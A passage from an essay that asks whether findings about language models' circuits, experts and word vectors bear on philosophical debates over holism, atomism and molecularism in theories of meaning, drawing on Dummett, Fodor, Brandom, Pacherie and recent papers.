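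Another difference is that experts are parts of the network, while Dummett's fragment is part of the vocabulary. The reduced model can still read and produce every token it could before, including "squirrel". Its exam results show that it can answer mathematics questions without most of its experts, but not that "triangle" would keep its meaning in a language without "squirrel". To test that, Wang and colleagues would have to remove words as well as experts.

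### Maps that go out of date

To remove a body of knowledge from an ordinary model, a researcher first has to locate it, and its location may change with further training. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced circuits in Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B while continuing to train the models on tasks such as arithmetic and choosing pronouns of the right gender. The circuits kept changing, even for the pronoun task, which the model could already do with over 85% accuracy. Connections involving attention changed much more than those involving MLP blocks. Chen and colleagues infer that skills move more readily than factual knowledge.

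They measured movement by adding up the changes in every connection's effect, so a circuit that only grew stronger would seem to have moved. But they report that training also replaced many of the pronoun circuit's most important components, which is harder to explain as strengthening.

They also tested whether a circuit found before training helps guide that training. They located 800 components important for arithmetic and trained only those, freezing the rest of the network. The model did about as well when they chose 800 components at random. Locating the right components helped slightly more when they tried to remove biological facts. The model then got 73.6% of the biology questions wrong, compared with 71.6% when the components were random, and did slightly better on general questions. This fits their view that facts move less than skills during training, but the advantage is small.

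A map of where an ordinary model stores its knowledge may therefore be accurate only for the version examined. With reserved parameters, engineers don't have to search for the knowledge, because they decide in advance where it will go. But Roland and colleagues don't know whether the later training that turns a model into a chatbot would strengthen or erode the separation.

### What leaves with the subject

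These methods show that a network can keep its subjects in largely separate parts with little loss to its other abilities, but not that ordinary models are organised this way. The standard model that Wang and colleagues tested is better evidence about ordinary training, and it needed most of its experts. Its subjects might still be separate in some way that doesn't match the division into experts, but imposing a separation on a different model can't show this.

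Even if a subject could be removed without damaging the rest of the model, beliefs about that subject would be removed too. A model that loses biology loses the information that mitochondria have their own DNA, along with whatever fixes the meaning of "mitochondrion". The model that gave Samuel robots may no longer be able to use the word "alien", or it may only no longer associate whirring sounds with spaceships. Someone who had never read any science fiction might also think of a machine first and still know what an alien is.

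To separate the meaning of "alien" from beliefs about what aliens look like, a researcher would have to remove the model's link between "alien" and "from another world" while keeping its associations with green skin and large eyes, and then do the reverse. Methods that sort texts by subject can't do this, because a model can learn from the same story both what "alien" means and what aliens are supposed to look like.

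## Can facts about a network's parts settle what its words mean?

Suppose a researcher removed only a model's link between "alien" and "from another world". Whether this changed the word's meaning in that model would still depend on what meaning is. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) traces the disputes about these models to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, which no experiment on neurons will settle by itself. Philosophers who have compared the models with atomism and holism have mostly favoured holism, usually because of how the models learn from text rather than because of their internal circuits.

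### Holism by the back door

In *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, Havlík (2023) starts from Dummett's claim that understanding a word consists in understanding its representative sentences. For example, someone who understands "fragile" must understand "That plate is fragile". Havlík points out that such sentences contain other words, which have representative sentences of their own. Understanding "plate" might require understanding "The plate is on the table", which contains "table", and so on until the whole language is connected.

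Dummett could answer that the chains stop, because "plate" comes lower in the hierarchy than "fragile". Havlík concludes only that the necessary fragment could be the whole language, since nobody can say how large it has to be, and this doesn't refute Dummett's answer. Even very long chains would not make words depend on one another unless the chains led back to where they started.

Havlík calls his view semantic fragmentism. On this view, the unit of meaning is a corpus, a body of text whose parts belong to a common context, and a word's meaning is its relations to all the other expressions in the corpus. The corpus must be semantically saturated, which means it is large enough that adding more text would not change the meanings of the words already in it. Havlík thinks of the view as holistic but leaves the size of the corpus open. The view would be a local holism with rather large clusters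 if a few thousand sentences about farm animals could be saturated, and a global holism if only the whole language could be. He offers the definition as a theoretical description, not as a way of measuring anything.

### Adding Hemingway to Stein

Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, carried out something close to a measurement of saturation, although their aim was to defend holism against the charge that it makes meanings unstable. They built models that represent each word by the words that occur near it. In their simplest illustration, a word's vector lists how often it occurs near "paws", "bark" and "wing":

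dog = (50, 77, 3)

cat = (48, 4, 2)

bird = (0, 10, 47)

A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For counts like these, it is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they share no nonzero entries. The cosine is 0.61 for "dog" and "cat" and 0.06 for "cat" and "bird".

On this approach, a word's meaning lies in its distances from other words, not in its coordinates. Rotating a map changes every town's coordinates but none of the distances between towns. Grindrod and colleagues therefore compare a word's meaning in two models by comparing its nearest neighbours in each.

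For their first model, they counted which words occur within ten words of each other in Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans*, which is about 522,000 words long but uses only about 5,300 different words. They then added Ernest Hemingway's "A Clean, Well-Lighted Place", a story of just under 1,500 words, and counted again. For the second model, they trained Word2vec, a small neural network that learns word vectors by predicting words from their contexts. They trained it on 372,194 Wikipedia articles, and then on the same articles plus the entire Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which made the text about 15% longer.

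| Word | Uses in the first text | Uses in the added text | Nearest neighbours afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| know | 1,405 | 3 | The same nine, in the same order |
| glass | 2 | 5 | Nine new ones |
| can | very common | very common | The same ten, with the last two swapped |
| atomism | 9 | 662 | Seven of the same ten, in a different order |

In Stein's novel, the nearest neighbours of "glass" include "chandeliers" and "prisms". After the addition of Hemingway's story, which is set in a café, the neighbours of "glass" include "saucer" and "waiter". The change for "atomism" is harder to interpret because Word2vec starts from random numbers, so some neighbours might have changed without any new text.

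By Havlík's definition, Stein's novel seems to be saturated for "know" but not for "glass". This depends on treating a word's meaning as the order of its neighbours. The similarities all shifted a little, even for "know", whose similarity to "understand" rose from 0.95231 to 0.95284. If every such shift counts as a change of meaning, a short story about a café changed the meaning of "know", as a global holist would expect.

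Grindrod and colleagues accept holism and think this relative stability is enough for communication. Two people who understand "peas" slightly differently may not notice until one of them serves the other marrowfat peas. This is a good answer to the worry that holists can't explain how people understand each other, but it doesn't support molecularism. "Know" keeps its neighbours because more than a thousand other uses hold it in place, so its stability comes from having many connections rather than few.

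The comparison also matches neighbours by spelling. If "waiter" is near "glass" for two speakers, that shows a similarity in meaning only if "waiter" means much the same for both. Fodor and LePore would say that this is what a holist has to explain. The problem matters less here than it would for two people who had read different books, because both models were trained on mostly the same text.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites this work where it lists distributional theories among the routes to holism. But the way a model learns doesn't settle which theory it fits. In *Semantic Holism and Word Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, Musil (2020) argues that the two versions of Word2vec fit different theories. One version adjusts a word's vector until it predicts the surrounding words, which Musil considers holistic. The other predicts a word from its surroundings, which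 Musil considers implicitly atomistic. Grindrod and colleagues used the second version but treat it as holistic. Musil sets molecularism aside to keep the discussion simple.

### Inferring without logic

Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, think that Robert Brandom's theory of meaning suits language models better than a distributional one. Brandom explains meaning by the inferences that speakers accept from one another as correct. Many of these are what Wilfrid Sellars called material inferences, such as the one from "This is an apple" to "This is a fruit". Sellars thought this inference was good without the added premise that all apples are fruit. Arai and Tsugawa argue that language models infer in Sellars's way, because they learn their inferences from examples in text without being given rules of logic.

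Arai and Tsugawa also defend inferentialism against Fodor and LePore's objection that inferential roles don't combine as meanings do, since someone may infer "dangerous" from "brown cow" but not from either word alone. They reply that this objection relies on the analytic/synthetic distinction, which Quine undermined and which language models don't use. But Fodor and LePore agree with Quine, and say that inferentialists are the ones who need the distinction, to keep "dangerous" out of the meaning of "brown cow", so giving it up doesn't remove the difficulty. Arai and Tsugawa have a stronger reply when they follow Brandom in denying that the meaning of a phrase always depends only on the meanings of its parts.

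### The argument from mechanism

Arai and Tsugawa do draw on circuits at one point. They suggest that attention and induction heads, which repeat earlier patterns in a text, link a word like "it" to an earlier phrase such as "that pig", so that a model can interpret "it" without any connection to real pigs. But neither they nor the other philosophers argue from circuits to local holism. Someone who wanted to do that would have to argue roughly as follows:

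1. The meaning of a word in a language model is its inferential role, the pattern of inferences that the model is disposed to draw with it.
2. The model's circuits produce these dispositions.
3. The circuits behind a word's use are bounded, and their parts stand for related contents.
4. The word's meaning therefore depends only on a small cluster of related contents.

The argument is a reconstruction, and no philosopher seems to have published the whole of it. Premise 1 has the most published support. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill used conceptual role semantics, a close relative of inferentialism, to defend the view that models' words have meanings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) presents their view as an alternative to theories on which words get their meanings from links to the world. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) rejects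 their conclusion and points out that conceptual role semantics applies most naturally to words like "and", which don't stand for anything in the world.

Arai and Tsugawa come close to premise 2 when they say that a model stores its ability to infer in the parameters of its higher layers, but they report no experiments that show this. A local holist would have to add premise 3 and the step to the conclusion. Interpretability researchers have some evidence for premise 3, such as Shone and Dunlap's finding that the neurons behind a fact generally represent related concepts. They offer it as evidence about networks, not about theories of meaning.

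### Beliefs in the same circuits

A circuit that takes a model from "Dallas" to "Texas" carries a belief about geography, but it may have no feature that distinguishes it from a circuit that takes the model from "bachelor" to "unmarried". Arai and Tsugawa would expect this, because a model learns "All bachelors are unmarried" and "Brown cows are dangerous" in the same way, from the same unlabelled text. So Quine's problem returns, and a philosopher who says that only some circuits contribute to meaning again has to explain why the others don't.

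But a system can learn two things in the same way and treat them differently afterwards. Someone who learned chess only by watching games would notice two regularities, that bishops move diagonally and that many players begin by advancing the king's pawn. If a player opened with a knight, she would think it unusual, but if he moved a bishop straight ahead, she would think he was cheating.

Pacherie builds on this kind of difference in suggesting that molecularists need only what a system treats as if it were analytic. In *Faut-il avoir peur du holisme sémantique?*, Pacherie (1997) calls "All A are B" quasi-analytic if we could never replace it with "Most A are B", but only with "A are not B". If we found tigers without stripes, we would replace "All tigers are striped" with "Most tigers are striped", so that sentence isn't quasi-analytic. "All tigers are animals" is different. If some of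 the things we call tigers turned out to be robots, we would say that the robots weren't tigers rather than retreat to "Most tigers are animals". We would give up the sentence only if all of them were robots, and then we would say that tigers are not animals.

Fodor doubts that psychology can provide such a distinction because he thinks people form beliefs much as scientists confirm theories. Pacherie replies that science is a long collective effort to overcome the limits of individual reasoning, whereas people in everyday life must decide with little time and information.

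A researcher could try the test on a language model by telling it that zoologists have discovered robots among the tigers, seeing how it revises what it says, and looking for the parts responsible. Those parts would be more direct evidence about meaning than a circuit for naming state capitals is.

The test has two weaknesses, however. First, "All gold has atomic number 79" passes it, since we would say that a sample with a different number wasn't gold, yet people talked about gold for thousands of years before anyone knew of atomic numbers. Second, Pacherie explains the results by biases, some of them inborn, that guide how children sort things into kinds, whereas a language model has presumably picked up any such pattern from people's writing. It might repeat what people would say about robot tigers without protecting any of its own inferences.

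### Importance by degrees

Circuits also seem unlikely to provide the principled line that Fodor and LePore demand. Arora and colleagues kept neurons that contributed at least 0.5% of the total effect, but nothing about meaning changes at 0.5%, and any other threshold would be just as arbitrary.

Pacherie's proposal may not need such a line. She sorts a person's beliefs about tigers into three groups. The belief that tigers are animals is quasi-analytic. The belief that they are striped isn't, but it contributes to the meaning because stripes are a good sign of a tiger. The belief that the tiger in the Vincennes zoo has rheumatism is merely encyclopaedic. Pacherie admits that these groups have no sharp boundaries, but says this would be a weakness only if we couldn't firmly identify the core of the concept, which her test is meant to do. The core keeps the meaning stable, while the other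 beliefs can count towards it to different degrees.

This answers the objection by relying less on causal importance. "Animal" belongs to the core because of how people would revise the sentence, not because of how strongly they associate it with "tiger". A model might link "Paris" with "Eiffel Tower" much more strongly than "tiger" with "animal", although nobody thinks the Eiffel Tower is part of what "Paris" means. Even outside the core, Pacherie grades a belief by how well it helps people recognise tigers and how closely it reflects the causes that make tigers what they are, neither of which is the same as how much a neuron adds to a logit.

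### Features as detectors

An atomist can accept that all the circuits researchers have found exist and still deny that any of them determines a meaning. On a theory like Fodor's, a "Texas" feature would mean Texas because it has a reliable causal connection with Texas. For a language model, that connection runs through the people who write about Texas. The "Dallas" features might help to maintain the connection, but they would add nothing to the meaning, so premise 1 would be false.

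Some philosophers think language models do have such connections to the world. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that the history of the words in a model's training text can provide them, though Havlík dismisses this kind of grounding as a myth. Søgaard (2025) concludes that models have both inferential and referential meaning. If so, atomism about reference would be compatible with local holism about inferential role.

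The best reply to the atomist is that detection alone doesn't determine what a feature means. One of the two "Dallas" neurons in Arora and colleagues' circuit responds mainly to Houston. An atomist has to decide whether it means Houston and responds to Dallas in error, or means something broader, such as cities in Texas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that atomists have tried to identify such errors by appealing to ideal conditions, to the situations in which someone learned a word, and to which causal connections depend on others. They still disagree about which approach is most promising. An inferentialist can also consider how the model uses the neuron's output, for example to name the capital of Texas.

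Pacherie also argues from the story of Oedipus, who wanted to marry Jocasta but did not want to marry his mother. If "Jocasta" and "my mother" had the same meaning for him because they picked out the same woman, he should have been pleased to learn that Jocasta was his mother, but he put out his eyes. A language model might have one feature for "Jocasta" and another for "the mother of Oedipus", and continue a story differently depending on which was active. Fodor tries to explain such differences without appealing to meaning, so the example doesn't refute him. But it does show that his notion of meaning leaves out something we need to explain what people do, and probably what models write.

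### Rules that belong to a community

For Brandom, the inferences that matter to meaning are those that speakers hold one another to. If he is right, examining the inside of one language model can't settle what a word means, because the rules for using the word belong to a practice shared among speakers. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, argues that language models don't take part in this practice at all. Their output conforms to the patterns of good inference, but following a rule requires more than conforming to it. A speaker who makes a claim commits herself to it, and others can challenge her and expect her to withdraw it or give reasons. Poibeau, in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, also draws on Brandom to shift attention from reference to commitment and accountability.

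Arai and Tsugawa think that training can supply some of what is missing. Companies ask people to compare a model's answers, and adjust the model to give answers more like the preferred ones. Arai and Tsugawa compare a poor rating to the sanctions by which a community enforces its rules. Sambrotta argues that this kind of training only adjusts the model's statistics. It at least seems an imprecise way to teach rules of inference, because a person can prefer one whole answer to another without saying which inference in the worse one was mistaken. But parents also correct children with imprecise signals, such as frowns.

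A local holist can avoid this dispute by claiming less. Perhaps the community's rules of inference fix what "gold" means in English, while a model's circuits show only which of those inferences the model has mastered and how they depend on one another. The argument from mechanism would then support local holism about the model's grasp of the word, but not about the word's public meaning.

Appealing to public rules doesn't settle whether public meaning is local, either. Suppose the meaning of "gold" includes every inference that people ought to draw with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that one of these might be the inference to "is worth less per ounce than platinum", which would stop being correct if the price of gold rose far enough. The meaning of "gold" would then change with the market, even though people could still understand earlier statements about gold. Someone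 who locates meaning in public rules therefore also has to say which rules count toward it.

### Small episodes and large dispositions

Premise 1 identifies a word's meaning with everything the model is disposed to infer with it, in any text. A circuit describes what the model does with one prompt or one kind of task, so a word could have a small circuit on every occasion and still have an inferential role that involved the whole network. Llama used 257 of its roughly 459,000 MLP neurons to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. A question about the city's football team or President Kennedy's assassination might use others. If every question about Dallas used 257 neurons and no two shared any, fewer than 1,800 questions would use every MLP neuron in the model. Real circuits overlap, so it would take more questions than that.

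This objection threatens the step from premise 3 to the conclusion, and the best reply is to count the neurons involved across many texts. A researcher could trace what the model does with "Dallas" in more and more varied texts, leave out the neurons that it uses for almost every word, and count how many different neurons remain. If the total levelled off, the word's whole role would be bounded. If it kept rising, small circuits would be no evidence of a small role. The neurons would also have to stand for related contents to form the kind of cluster that a local holist describes.

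The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a meaning from the facts that determine it. This allows a further reply: even if every change in a network slightly altered all the model's dispositions, the meanings of its words need not all change. In Grindrod and colleagues' first model, adding Hemingway's story altered the numbers for "know" but not the order of its neighbours. If meaning depends on that order, many different sets of numbers give the same meaning.

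This reply rebuts the claim that every change in use changes every meaning. But it doesn't show that meanings are local, because the order of a word's neighbours could stay the same through small changes and still depend on the whole corpus. A local holist would need to show that even large changes in the use of "squirrel" don't change the meaning of "Colosseum".

### Different neurons on different occasions

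Li and Subramani found that circuits made of neurons were specific to a task but varied greatly from one example to the next. Molecularists can't easily use this result, because they need the same few inferences to fix a word's meaning in every context. The result seems to fit Bilgrami's view better, since he lets the beliefs that fix a word's meaning change from one conversation to another. But this is only an analogy, because his view is about which beliefs, not which neurons, matter when people talk to each other.

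Word2vec gives a word the same vector wherever it occurs. A transformer also starts with a fixed vector for each token but then changes it to reflect the surrounding text. In Arai and Tsugawa's example, "bank" ends up with different vectors in texts about rivers and texts about finance. The starting vector might correspond to Bilgrami's aggregate content, which reflects everything a person believes about a thing, and the later vectors to his local contents.

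The example of "bank" is of limited use, because the word is ambiguous and any theory of meaning should separate its two senses. Bilgrami's claim is more surprising, since "sugar" isn't ambiguous between talk of coffee and talk of dentistry. Li and Subramani didn't test this kind of case. In their Boolean logic task, the neurons varied even though the same rules of logic were relevant throughout, which Bilgrami's view gives no reason to expect.

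Local content is also shared between people, but Li and Subramani examined how individual models handle different prompts. To test the analogy properly, researchers would have to compare two models that had learned different things about sugar and check whether they drew on the same beliefs when the topic was coffee. They couldn't do this by matching neurons, since neurons in separately trained models don't correspond one to one.

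The varying neurons do not refute molecularism either. Several parts of a network can do the same job, so different neurons might support the same few inferences on different occasions. The word's meaning would then be as constant as molecularism requires.
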